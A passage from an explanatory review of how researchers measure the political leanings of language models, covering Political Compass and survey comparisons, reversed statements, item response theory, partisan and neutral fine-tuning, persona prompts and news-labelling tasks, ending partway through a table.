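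Models can also lean towards answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found this tendency in English after giving five models classification tasks on legal texts. Most leaned towards "no" even when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. This may be a bias towards the word rather than the position. Such a bias could affect answers to a yes-or-no questionnaire, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-3.5 and Mistral wrote whole opinion pieces against the propositions.

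## The same models on Political Compass and World Values Survey statements

A model that tends to agree or disagree with whatever it reads can look left-wing or right-wing just because of the statements a test contains. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn and colleagues tried to remove this effect and compared 11 models' responses to statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey under the same conditions. If both sets measure political leaning well, a model should score about the same on each. Several models did not, and the researchers concluded that the Compass exaggerates how far left some of them lean.

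### How the study collected 88,110 replies

The study used all 62 Compass propositions and 27 statements based on political items in the World Values Survey. GPT-4 wrote two more versions of each, a paraphrase and a statement with the opposite political meaning. One of the researchers checked all 178 new versions, found two that were wrong and had GPT-4 redo them.

Each statement appeared with ten different openings. One asked for a number from 1 to 5, and another was blank, so the model saw only the statement. Most of the rest asked for a response or an opinion, and two asked the model to decide whether the statement was true. With three runs of every combination, the 11 models produced 88,110 replies. A stance classifier labelled the free-text replies.

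Faulborn and colleagues used the Political Compass's propositions but not its scoring rule, so none of their results is a Political Compass score. They weighted every proposition equally and counted strong agreement the same as mild agreement. Two of the researchers classified each statement as economic or cultural and decided whether agreeing with it is left-wing or right-wing.

### Why agreeing with both versions counts as no lean

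The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). It is (*B*right − *B*left) / 2, where each *B* is the share of replies that agree with that side's statements minus the share that disagree. For example, if a model agrees with left-wing statements 70 per cent of the time and disagrees 20 per cent of the time, *B*left is 0.5. If it agrees with right-wing statements 30 per cent of the time and disagrees 60 per cent of the time, *B*right is −0.3, and the score is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4.

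Before this calculation, the researchers swap "agree" and "disagree" for every reply to a reversed statement, so disagreeing with the reverse of a left-wing statement counts as agreeing with the original. The table shows how a pair of replies counts.

| Reply to a left-wing statement | Reply to its reverse | How the pair counts | *B* for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Disagree | Two agreements | +1 |
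| Agree | Agree | One agreement, one disagreement | 0 |
| Disagree | Disagree | One disagreement, one agreement | 0 |
| Disagree | Agree | Two disagreements | −1 |

A model that agrees with both versions has not taken a side, so its replies cancel out.

The cancellation within one statement is incomplete because each statement appears twice with its original meaning and only once reversed. A model that agrees with all three versions gets a *B* of one third. But it gets the same figure for the right-wing statements, so the subtraction in the second step brings the score to zero.

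Each reversed statement also has to be the opposite of the original, and some of GPT-4's are not. One survey statement is in favour of a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, and GPT-4's reversal is that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament. Someone who wants parliament to stand up to the leader could reject both, and the method would treat those two replies as a habit of disagreeing whatever the statement says.

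In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) took 239 statements from questionnaires that help European voters choose a party. Native speakers wrote two reversed versions of each, one by adding a word such as "not" and one by changing a key verb or adjective. The researchers judged a model's politics only on statements where its position stayed the same under every change of wording. This is stricter than the approach of Faulborn and colleagues, who include contradictory answers in their averages.

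The larger models' answers in that study mostly agreed with left-wing parties but also favoured right-wing law-and-order policies. Discarding unstable answers makes such findings more reliable, but it also leaves out the subjects on which a model has no settled position, so the model can appear to have consistent positions on more subjects than it does.

Reversed statements can be used to measure a habit of agreeing as well as to cancel it. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* calculates a model's trait as half the difference between its average answers to ordinary and reversed items, and its response habit as half their sum, with answers measured from the midpoint of the scale. The same calculation can be applied to left-wing and right-wing statements. If the figures in the worked example came only from original wordings, half the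 sum would be (0.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.1, a slight tendency to agree.

That study compared its 56 models with 20,993 people who had taken the same personality test. People who agreed more with the ordinary items tended to agree less with the reversed ones (correlations between −0.69 and −0.82), whereas models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other as well (+0.61 to +0.81). Response habits accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, but only 9 to 16 per cent of those between people.

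### What the eleven models scored

No model was clearly on the right. In all three families of open models (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), the instruction-tuned versions were to the left of the base versions, which scored around zero. The models furthest to the left scored roughly −0.5 on each dimension, about halfway to the edge of the chart. GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 leaned well to the left, more so on the Compass propositions than on the survey statements.

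The instruction-tuned models stayed on the left with nearly every prompt opening, but the base models did not. Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "please respond". A base model's score of about zero is therefore an average of conflicting results, and poor evidence that the model is neutral.

For eight of the 11 models, asking for a number from 1 to 5 gave a score far from the average for the other openings. The direction of the shift varied, with the smaller instruction-tuned Falcon model becoming more right-wing and one of the Llama 2 chatbots more left-wing. This agrees with what Röttger and colleagues found when they compared forced choices with open-ended responses.

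Faulborn and colleagues also compared how the two sets of statements rank the models. They report a Kendall's tau of 0.60 on the cultural dimension and 0.71 on the economic one. Kendall's tau takes every pair of models and checks whether both sets put the two in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Eleven models make 55 pairs. Assuming no ties, a tau of 0.60 means that 44 pairs are in the same order and 11 are not. For a tau of 0.71, the counts are 47 and 8. Both values would be higher as ordinary correlations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a tau of 0.60 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.81.

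Much of this agreement may reflect the gap between base and instruction-tuned models. Seven of the 11 models are tuned and four are not, so 28 of the 55 possible pairs contain one of each. If two tests separated the groups perfectly but ranked the models within each group at random, their tau would average 28/55, or 0.51. The real separation was less clean because GPT-4 scored near the base models. Still, the high figures don't show that the two sets of statements give the same answer about which of two chatbots is further left, which is what most readers want to know.

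### Whether the results hold for newer models

Faulborn and colleagues published the study in July 2025, but the models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of the two sets of statements. Researchers have retested some of the individual findings on newer models, with mixed results.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* also found that instruction tuning shifts models to the left. It compared base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using policy questions that US voters had also answered. Tuning moved the three models left by between 1.0 and 3.4 points, to about −2.75, on a scale where strong Democrats averaged −3.06 in 2022. The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned ones were about as consistent as strong partisans. The tuned models therefore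 come closer than the base models to having an ideology as Faulborn and colleagues define it, since their definition requires consistent positions.

GPT-4's successors may not share its place near the centre. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a forced-choice version of the Compass in English. The economic scores were almost identical, at −5.65 for GPT-3.5, −5.68 for GPT-4o and −5.71 for GPT-5.2. On the social axis, the two newer models were more libertarian than GPT-3.5. The method differs too much from free-text replies for a direct comparison, but these scores do not suggest that OpenAI's models have moved to the centre.

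Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, applied a version of the formula to eight newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, using only the Compass propositions. All eight models scored on the left, from −0.57 to −0.92 on the economic dimension and from −0.25 to −0.81 on the social one. A score of −0.92 means the model took the left-wing side about 96 per cent of the time, averaged over left-wing and right-wing statements.

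These scores are much further left than the −0.5 of the older models, but the method could explain the gap. Löhr and colleagues let the models only agree or disagree, so a model that would have answered "it depends" had to choose one, and a weak preference counted as much as a strong one. They also used no reversed statements.

### Whether the Compass exaggerates

The claim that the Compass exaggerates a model's lean assumes that the survey statements measure it accurately. Faulborn and colleagues prefer the survey because researchers designed, tested and documented it, while the makers of the Compass have not done the same for their test. That is a good reason to expect the survey to measure lean better. But neither result has been checked against anything else, so the survey's lower score could just as well be an understatement.

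The paper gives two of GPT-3.5's replies as an example of the problem. The model agreed with the Compass proposition that people who can work but refuse to "should not expect society's support", which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with the survey statement that the government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for, which counts as a left-wing answer. The researchers attribute the opposite results to how the statements are framed.

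A person could easily accept both. Many supporters of a generous welfare state think it should help people who cannot work or cannot find a job, but give less to those who turn jobs down. The example shows that a score depends on which statements a researcher picks. It isn't evidence that the Compass pushes GPT-3.5 to the left, because here the Compass proposition produced the right-wing answer.

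The statistical evidence is stronger, though limited. The overall scores on the two sets differed significantly for four of the 11 models, including GPT-3.5. Faulborn and colleagues calculated margins of error by drawing repeated random samples from their data, probably from the replies. Those margins indicate how precisely they measured a model's response to these particular statements, but not whether another 27 survey statements would have given the same result.

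Levy Yeyati and colleagues resampled the propositions to check whether a difference depended on a handful of them. When they compared Spanish with English, five propositions accounted for 57 per cent of the total movement on the economic axis. A difference between two short lists of statements could depend just as heavily on a few of them.

Three choices in the method could also have affected the comparison, the first being how the statements were labelled. The two researchers who labelled them as left-wing or right-wing had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. If about half the statements were left-wing, they would have disagreed on roughly ten of the 89. A single label can matter when a dimension has few statements. For example, if a model took the left-wing side on seven left-wing and seven right-wing statements, it would score −1. Relabelling one of the left-wing statements as right-wing would change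 the score to −0.875.

The method also required a label for statements with no obvious politics. Agreeing with the astrology proposition had to count as either left-wing or right-wing, even though the researchers call the proposition irrelevant.

The second choice was to discard the replies that the classifier was unsure about, which made up a third of the total. If the classifier had more trouble with neutral replies to Compass propositions, the Compass scores would be too extreme, because dropping neutral replies pushes a score away from zero. If the loss was even across both sets, it would do little harm.

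Third, Faulborn and colleagues turned the survey's items into statements. For example, they kept one end of the ten-point item on government and individual responsibility and asked the model to respond to it. This made the survey comparable with the Compass, but it removed the middle of the scale and any mention of the alternative. It also meant that the model's answers could no longer be compared directly with those of the tens of thousands of people who answered the original question. Nobody knows what an average German or American would score on the new statements, so a score of −0.4 can't be described as left or right of any country's public.

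Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, kept that link when comparing two other instruments. The first was Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions that 184 members of parliament had also answered. The 66 models tested agreed most with the left, and their agreement fell steadily towards the right. For the second, Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. These models looked centrist, and their votes varied with the language of the prompt.

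Two of the nine models voted "no" on 83 to 94 per cent of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, though a habit of answering "no" would produce the same pattern. The study supports the view that a model's lean depends on the instrument, without assuming that either instrument is the correct one.

### Estimating the weight of each statement

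Faulborn and colleagues gave every statement the same weight and chose its direction themselves. Item response theory, a family of statistical models common in educational testing, estimates both from the answers. In the version with two parameters per item, the probability that a respondent agrees is

*P*(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the respondent's position from left to right, *b* is the position at which agreement and disagreement are equally likely, and *a* is the weight of the item. The table uses invented values.

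| Statement | *a* | *b* | Agreement at *θ* = −1 (left) | Agreement at *θ* = +1 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly right-wing | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Clearly left-wing | −2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Barely political | 0.2 | 0 | 45% | 55% |
| Nearly everyone agrees | 2 | −3 | 98% | Almost 100% |

An answer to the third statement is a weak indicator of a person's politics, and the method would give it almost no influence on the score. A proposition such as the one on astrology might be of this kind. The fourth statement has a large weight but only separates people on the far left from everyone else.

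Political scientists use a close relative of this model to place legislators by their votes. As *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) explains, each bill offers a choice between two policies, and legislators tend to vote for the one nearer their own position. If the two policies are at *y* (yes) and *n* (no), and the appeal of each falls with the square of its distance from the legislator, the advantage of voting yes is

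(*θ* − *n*)² − (*θ* − *y*)² = 2(*y* − *n*)(*θ* − (*y* + *n*)/2).

This has the same form as *a*(*θ* − *b*). The weight is large when the two policies are far apart, and *b* is the point halfway between them.

The answers show which statements go together, but not which end of the scale is the left. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), a study of political attitudes in 155 countries, points out that reversing the sign of every weight and every position leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose the direction themselves. For a single connected set of statements, that one choice could replace the 89 separate labels in Faulborn and colleagues' study.

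The method would need many respondents with different views to estimate 178 values for 89 statements. The 11 models are far too few, and most of them lean the same way.

### Applying item response theory to models

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* addressed the shortage by training models to have known leanings. It compared a liberal and a conservative version of GPT-3.5 and of a small Llama 3.2 model with the two originals. All six models responded freely to 105 statements on economic and social issues, 105 times each. Another model then sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

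The authors first estimated how strongly a model tends to avoid political statements, and then estimated its leaning from the replies that did take a position. The original GPT-3.5 avoided a position in 92.55 per cent of its replies and the original Llama in 55.02 per cent. The four retrained versions did so in 0.42 to 12.56 per cent. In estimated leaning, both originals fell between their liberal and conservative versions. The authors conclude that ordinary chatbots are less ideological than earlier studies had claimed.

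Measuring avoidance separately from leaning is an improvement on a score that counts avoidance as moderation. But GPT-3.5's position in the second stage is based on only about 7 per cent of its replies. The weights also depend on the retrained models. They show which statements best separate those versions, and these may differ from the statements that separate liberal from conservative Americans. Because the endpoints come from models trained to be partisan, "between the two" covers a wide range of positions.

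The formula in the paper also has a minus sign in the denominator where the standard model has a plus. With a minus, the formula can give impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1. This is probably a misprint, since the authors fitted the model with a standard software package.

Human respondents make better reference points. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* fitted a one-dimensional item response model to the votes of US Supreme Court justices in 1,749 cases, together with the votes of models told to act as a justice. Every model shown was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. The same research found the models moderate compared with the court but strongly liberal compared with ordinary voters, so the choice of human comparison group matters too.

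A similar design could test the claim about the Compass. Researchers could ask a few thousand people to respond to all 89 statements and use the answers to estimate each statement's weight. They could then place each model on a common scale using either set of statements, and see whether the Compass propositions still put GPT-3.5 further left. They would first have to check that the weights apply to models. Otherwise, a model that rejects astrology, for example, could be assigned a political leaning only because voters who reject astrology tend to have that leaning.

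## Retraining a model or giving it a persona, then testing it again

Researchers can also check an instrument by deliberately changing a model and retesting it. A sound instrument should give a different score after the model has learned partisan views, and roughly the same score after it has learned something unrelated, such as mathematics. The Political Compass does well at detecting partisan training, but less well at giving a stable score after unrelated training.

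### Further training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. News outlets and the forum site Reddit each supplied a left-leaning, a central and a right-leaning collection. To avoid creating hateful models, the researchers removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful.

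RoBERTa fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation, so the researchers followed each Compass proposition with "I [blank] with this statement" and compared the probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose".

The scores generally moved towards the politics of the training text. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news text. News text had the larger effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. Shifts in opposite directions probably cancel in the 1.60 average, since a single 6-point shift among the three Reddit collections would otherwise make the average at least 2. Training RoBERTa for longer on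 more text did not push its scores to the ends of the scales.

The researchers then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly varied, but the models differed in which groups they were best at detecting it against.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
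|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The pattern is clear for the first two groups and weaker for the others. Of the two right-leaning versions, one was the best at detecting hate speech against men and the other was the worst. On misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse.

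These results show that partisan text can change both a model's Compass score and its judgements, but not that the score predicts the judgements. The collections of text also differed in vocabulary and subject matter, and four versions of the model are too few to separate these influences.

Rozado did something similar with a chatbot model, GPT-3.5, in the same 2024 study that gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots. He used fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, to make three versions:

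| Version | Main sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by writers such as Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | A think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, and Steve McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

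LeftWingGPT moved left and RightWingGPT moved right on the Compass and three other tests with two scales. DepolarizingGPT was closer to the centre on average, which Rozado attributes to moderate answers rather than strong ones that cancel out. The other seven tests gave similar results.

The tests can therefore detect a large, deliberate change. This change was easy to detect because each training set included answers to political questions, written by GPT-3.5 in the desired style, and the tests also consist of political questions. Rozado did not train a version on text without politics, so the experiment can't show whether such training would have left the scores unchanged.

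### Training on film reviews and mathematics

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, added that control. They took four small open models, from Google's Gemma 3 4B to Meta's Llama 3 8B, and fine-tuned each on eight datasets. Four datasets were political and four were not, in matching pairs:

| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
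| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled by political leaning |
| Conversation | General conversations | US voters' conversations with models about politics |
| Answering questions | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | Political news |

They tested the original models and all the fine-tuned versions with ten prompts and eight combinations of decoding settings, which control how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. That should have produced 2,880 results, but some versions did not answer all the propositions, leaving 2,693.

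Kamal and colleagues used analysis of variance, a method that compares differences between groups with differences inside them:

*F* = variation between the groups' averages / variation within the groups,

with both parts adjusted for the number of groups and scores. Suppose a model's economic scores are −3.2, −3.0 and −2.8 with one prompt and −2.2, −2.0 and −1.8 with another. The averages are a full point apart, while the scores within each group are close together, so *F* is high, at 37.5. If the prompt made no difference, a value this high would occur about four times in a thousand. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

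If the two averages were only 0.1 points apart, *F* would be 0.375, which chance could easily produce. With 100 tests per prompt and the same spread, the same gap would give an *F* of 12.5, which is highly significant. A difference can be significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, and still be too small to matter.

The prompt had a significant effect on both axes in all four models, as one would expect from earlier work on paraphrases. Fine-tuning did too, except on Falcon's economic score. In Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning also depended on the prompt.

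### Whether decoding settings matter

Kamal and colleagues conclude that decoding settings have little effect. They varied the temperature, the number of likely tokens the model may choose from (top-k), and the number of beams (how many possible continuations it develops in parallel). Temperature and top-k had no significant effect on any model's Compass score. The number of beams significantly affected both of Falcon's scores and, according to the published table but not the text, Llama's social score.

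The finding on temperature may be less informative than it looks. On 8 Values, which the researchers also used, *F* for temperature and top-k was zero to more than 25 decimal places in Falcon and Mistral, so the averages were identical across settings. This would happen if the program always chose the most likely tokens, because neither setting would then have any effect. The 80 tests of each Falcon or Mistral version would then include only 20 distinct tests, each counted four times, and the p-values would be too small.

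Debevc and colleagues calculated scores directly from the answer probabilities at temperatures from 0 to 2. In their four largest models, the total noise in the scores stayed roughly the same, but as the temperature fell, less of it came from the random choice of answers and more from the wording of the prompt. If researchers test only one prompt, a low temperature can therefore make a score look more stable than it is.

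### How often the scores moved, and how far

The next table gives the share of tasks on which fine-tuning significantly changed a model's score. The numbers in brackets are the average size of the change in Compass points, ignoring its direction, calculated from the differences that Kamal and colleagues publish. (Mistral's averages cover three of the four tasks.)

| Model | Social, neutral data | Social, political data | Economic, neutral data | Economic, political data |
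|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 75% (0.45) | 75% (1.52) | 75% (0.55) | 75% (1.27) |
| Llama 3 | 100% (0.96) | 75% (0.93) | 75% (1.59) | 50% (0.97) |
| Falcon | 100% (0.45) | 75% (0.74) | 25% (0.43) | 50% (0.44) |
| Mistral | 100% (1.67) | 100% (0.80) | 100% (2.88) | 100% (2.61) |

On average across models and axes, retraining on neutral data changed the score on 81 per cent of tasks, and retraining on political data changed it on 75 per cent. (Falcon's 75 per cent should probably be 50, because two of the four p-values behind it are above 0.05.) Kamal and colleagues see this as a problem for the test, since people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

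The statistically significant shifts varied widely in size. Retraining Falcon on film reviews changed its social score by only 0.32 points (p = 0.0007). Retraining Mistral on summaries of scientific papers changed its economic score by 4.28 points, more than the 3.69 points between the average chatbot Rozado tested and the centre. Llama's economic score changed by 3.20 points after retraining on mathematics problems, but by only 0.40 after retraining on political questions and answers.

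Gemma's results come closest to what we would expect from a sound test, because political data moved its scores two to three times as far as neutral data did. In Llama and Mistral, every published economic shift went in the same direction, whatever the training data. The training may have weakened something these models had learned earlier, or changed how readily they agree with statements. Reversed propositions could have revealed a tendency to agree, but the study did not use them.

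The comparison between the two kinds of data is also less damaging to the Compass than it seems. Kamal and colleagues did not choose the political datasets to favour one side, and a model trained on news from the left, centre and right has no obvious reason to move further than one trained on film reviews. It is more serious that neutral data moved the scores at all, sometimes by several points.

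Kamal and colleagues also trained only one fine-tuned model for almost every combination of model and dataset. They trained three copies on the scientific summaries, with different random starting points, but compared how well the copies summarised, not their positions on the Compass. Some of the shifts could therefore differ between copies.

### Whether small models limit the finding

All four models have at most 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers also quantized the models, storing those numbers less precisely to save memory. They repeated parts of the experiment on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, with and without quantization, and got broadly similar results. Debevc and colleagues also found that quantization affected scores less than any other factor in their larger models. Quantization is therefore unlikely to explain the shifts.

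The results may still depend on model size, and testing an even smaller model does little to rule this out. Debevc and colleagues' smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, answered no better than chance, so a model of that size may barely respond to the propositions. Testing a much larger model would be more useful.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with left-leaning, balanced or right-leaning answers, and on 100 questions about musical taste. The music answers expressed a preference for country in the "right" version and for pop, indie and hip-hop in the "left" version. The music data mentioned no parties, politicians or policies.

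The researchers tested these models with the Compass and OpinionQA, the collection of Pew survey questions. The last column below shows how much more closely a model's answers matched Democrats' answers than Republicans'.

| Training data | Economic axis | Social axis | Democratic lean on OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8.38 | −8.10 | 0.047 |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.00 | −9.49 | 0.072 |
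| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 | 0.034 |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.00 | −6.62 | 0.008 |
| "Left" music | −9.63 | −8.82 | 0.076 |
| "Right" music | +3.38 | +6.10 | −0.058 |

The Compass got the broad directions right, but it placed the model with balanced training slightly to the right of the one with right-leaning training. OpinionQA placed them in the expected order, and on that test the balanced data moved the model only a third as far as the right-leaning data did. Another test, made up of 159 forced choices, also gave the expected order. The share of left-leaning answers fell from 70 per cent to 59 per cent with balanced training and to 42 per cent with right-leaning training.

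Some movement after balanced training is reasonable, since GPT-4.1 started near the left edge and even-handed answers would pull it towards the centre. But the order of the two models is hard to justify, and it may come from the scoring. The study submitted only each model's most likely answer to each proposition, so a slight change in probability could flip an answer and move the score a lot. The chart also can't show the full size of a leftward shift that reaches its edge. GPT-4.1 started only 1.62 points from the left edge, and training on left-leaning economics moved it all the way there.

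The country-music result suggests that training data with no political content can change a model's politics. The same model's agreement with the far-right AfD also rose from 24 to 89 per cent on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government quiz that matches voters with parties, so the Compass score apparently reflected a real change in the model's answers. Musical taste has political associations in the United States that mathematics lacks, so this result does not explain all of the shifts that Kamal and colleagues found. But a score that moves after "neutral" training does not necessarily mean the test is faulty, and researchers need a different kind of test to determine whether it is.

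### Moving a model with a prompt

A persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a described person, can change the model's score without any training. Personas based on nationality, occupation, interests or political labels can all have this effect.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* had seven open models take the Political Compass test while playing each of 200,000 invented people, such as "a historian from Ankara who is specialized in the modern history of Turkish journalism".

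Most of these personas changed the result only modestly. A model's scores were on average 0.8 to 1.6 points from the middle of its cluster, and the clusters were mainly in the left-libertarian quadrant. Personas connected with history tended to score further left, and those connected with business further right. A few personas produced scores much further from the middle. Together, the results covered 14 to 35 per cent of the chart for the four smaller models and 37 to 49 per cent for the three larger ones.

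The study then added a political label to every persona. The table shows the average shifts on the economic axis, then the social axis.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian" | "Left-libertarian" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42, +2.66 | +0.68, −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52, +3.71 | −0.74, −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59, +1.36 | +2.83, −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82, +1.83 | +1.12, −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67, +7.18 | −1.02, −1.90 |
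| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20, +6.87 | −0.90, −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55, +6.88 | −1.77, −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, and the larger models by 5 to 7 points on most measures. The left-libertarian label had smaller effects on the larger models, partly because they were already in that quadrant. It also moved three of the smaller models to the right on economics, possibly because "libertarian" implies support for free markets in American usage. If so, the shift came from the ambiguous label and isn't evidence that these models are hard to steer with a persona.

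Löhr and colleagues compared persona prompts with translated versions of the Compass in eight models. Changing the language revealed stronger political stereotypes than naming a social group in the prompt did.

### The quadrant that models seldom reach

Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to answer as someone from each quadrant. They then counted how many of the most likely answers pointed in the requested direction, where chance would give 50 per cent. These are the results for the largest model in each family:

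| Persona | Gemma 3 27B, economic | Gemma 3 27B, social | Qwen 3 32B, economic | Qwen 3 32B, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% | 79% | 89% |
| Libertarian right | 85% | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 53% | 83% | 46% |
| Authoritarian right | 77% | 81% | 67% | 75% |

Models given the authoritarian-left persona gave left-wing answers on economics but did not consistently give authoritarian answers on social questions. Refusals don't explain this, because a search for typical refusal phrases found them in only 0.04 per cent of the models' written explanations for those social answers.

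Some of those explanations suggest that the Compass is partly at fault. Gemma 3 27B, playing an authoritarian leftist, rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. A communist who supports one-party rule could believably give that answer, but the Compass counts it as libertarian. Sakhawat and colleagues' conclusion that the social axis mainly measures cultural progressivism also suggests a fault in the Compass.

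Debevc and colleagues consider other explanations, such as a shortage of authoritarian-left writing in the training data or the effects of safety training, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. Giving the test to people who support authoritarian left-wing parties would show whether its propositions can identify such people.

### What steering shows about the default score

A model that moves to the requested side of the chart must be responding to the propositions and the persona, because a fixed preference for one answer position could not produce that movement. Testing with personas also helps in interpreting scores near the centre. Gemma 3 1B stayed at 50 per cent on both axes with every persona, so its central default score reflects an inability to take the test rather than moderate politics.

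Persona tests also show that a stable score need not reflect a settled view, since a model can score consistently in a role it has been assigned. Gemma 3 12B had a default economic score of −2.73, but scored −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. Its scores varied less across prompts with extreme personas than by default, and the standard deviation for the Marxist was only about 0.5 points.

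A model's default answers are still informative even if a persona can change them. A person can also fill in a questionnaire as a Marxist and still have political views of their own. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, it mostly softened its answers and kept their direction. Its share of "strongly" answers on economic items fell from 61 to 21 per cent, but 64 per cent of its answers still pointed left, compared with 71 per cent by default.

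The default score therefore describes how a model tends to answer when nobody assigns it a role. That matters for the many users who type a question without doing so, and less for a company that gives its chatbot a persona. Such a company would need to test the model with the persona's instructions in place, since even a short political label can move the result by more than the usual difference between two models.

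## Whether test scores match what models write and judge

Besides answering questionnaires, chatbots write essays, recommend policies and judge other people's texts. There is decent evidence that models with left-wing questionnaire scores also lean left in this work, but very little evidence that the scores predict which models lean furthest left in it.

The best evidence comes from studies that give the same models both a questionnaire and another task. Three large studies have done this, using news articles, free text, and votes on bills and court cases. Other studies examine only what models write, and their results can be compared with test scores only loosely because the topics and often the models differ.

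### Labelling the news

Sakhawat and colleagues gave a second task to the 26 models that had taken their three political tests. Each model read the headline and opening paragraph of about 1,000 English-language news articles from late 2025, and placed each article on a seven-point scale from far left (−3) to far right (+3). The researchers compared the resulting 27,000 or so labels with those on Ground News, a website that combines the ratings of several media monitors. They report results for five of the seven categories:

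| Ground News label | Average size of error | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 1.30 | 19.2% |
| Left | 1.00 | 42.4% |
| Centre | 0.69 | 47.6% |
| Right | 1.60 | 25.5% |
| Far right | 1.88 | 2.1% |

The models' labels were on average 0.26 points too far left. Sakhawat and colleagues take this to mean that models classify neutral articles as left-leaning. They treat the poor result on far-right articles as a separate problem, which they think safety training may have caused.

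The leftward average error and the larger error on far-right articles may be the same finding. Any wrong label for an article at one end of the scale must err towards the other end. With equal numbers of far-left and far-right articles, the average error would be (1.30 − 1.88) / 2, or −0.29, even if the models labelled every neutral article correctly. A general drift of 0.29 points to the left, combined with an equal reluctance to use either end of the scale, would also produce exactly this gap between far-left and far-right articles.

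The Ground News labels also mainly describe the outlet rather than the individual article. A far-right website may carry a plain report of a storm, and the opening, if that is all a model reads, may contain no sign of the outlet's politics. Random guessing among seven labels would be right 14 per cent of the time, so a result of 2.1 per cent suggests that the models hardly ever used the "far right" label for these articles.

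The researchers then tested whether a model's economic score predicted its errors on economic news. The correlation was 0.065, and they conclude that a model's expressed politics and its performance on such tasks are largely independent. That conclusion is too strong, because with 26 models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.44, so a moderate link remains possible. Nearly all the models also lean left on economics, and this lack of variation makes a link harder to detect. Feng and colleagues did find that models with different politics judged news differently, but only after training them on partisan text.

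### Rozado's combined measure

In January 2025 Rozado published a comparison of 20 chatbots and six base models for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. It also included LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, the two deliberately partisan models from the earlier study. He gave every model three political tests and analyzed its free text in three ways.

| Measure | Material | Chatbots | Base models |
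|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan phrases | All the texts below | Closer to Democrats in Congress | Same direction, much milder |
| Policy recommendations | 27 topics, 30 prompts each | Mostly left-leaning | Mostly left-leaning, generally milder |
| Tone towards public figures | 290 people, 15 prompts each | Warmer towards the left | Same direction, much milder |
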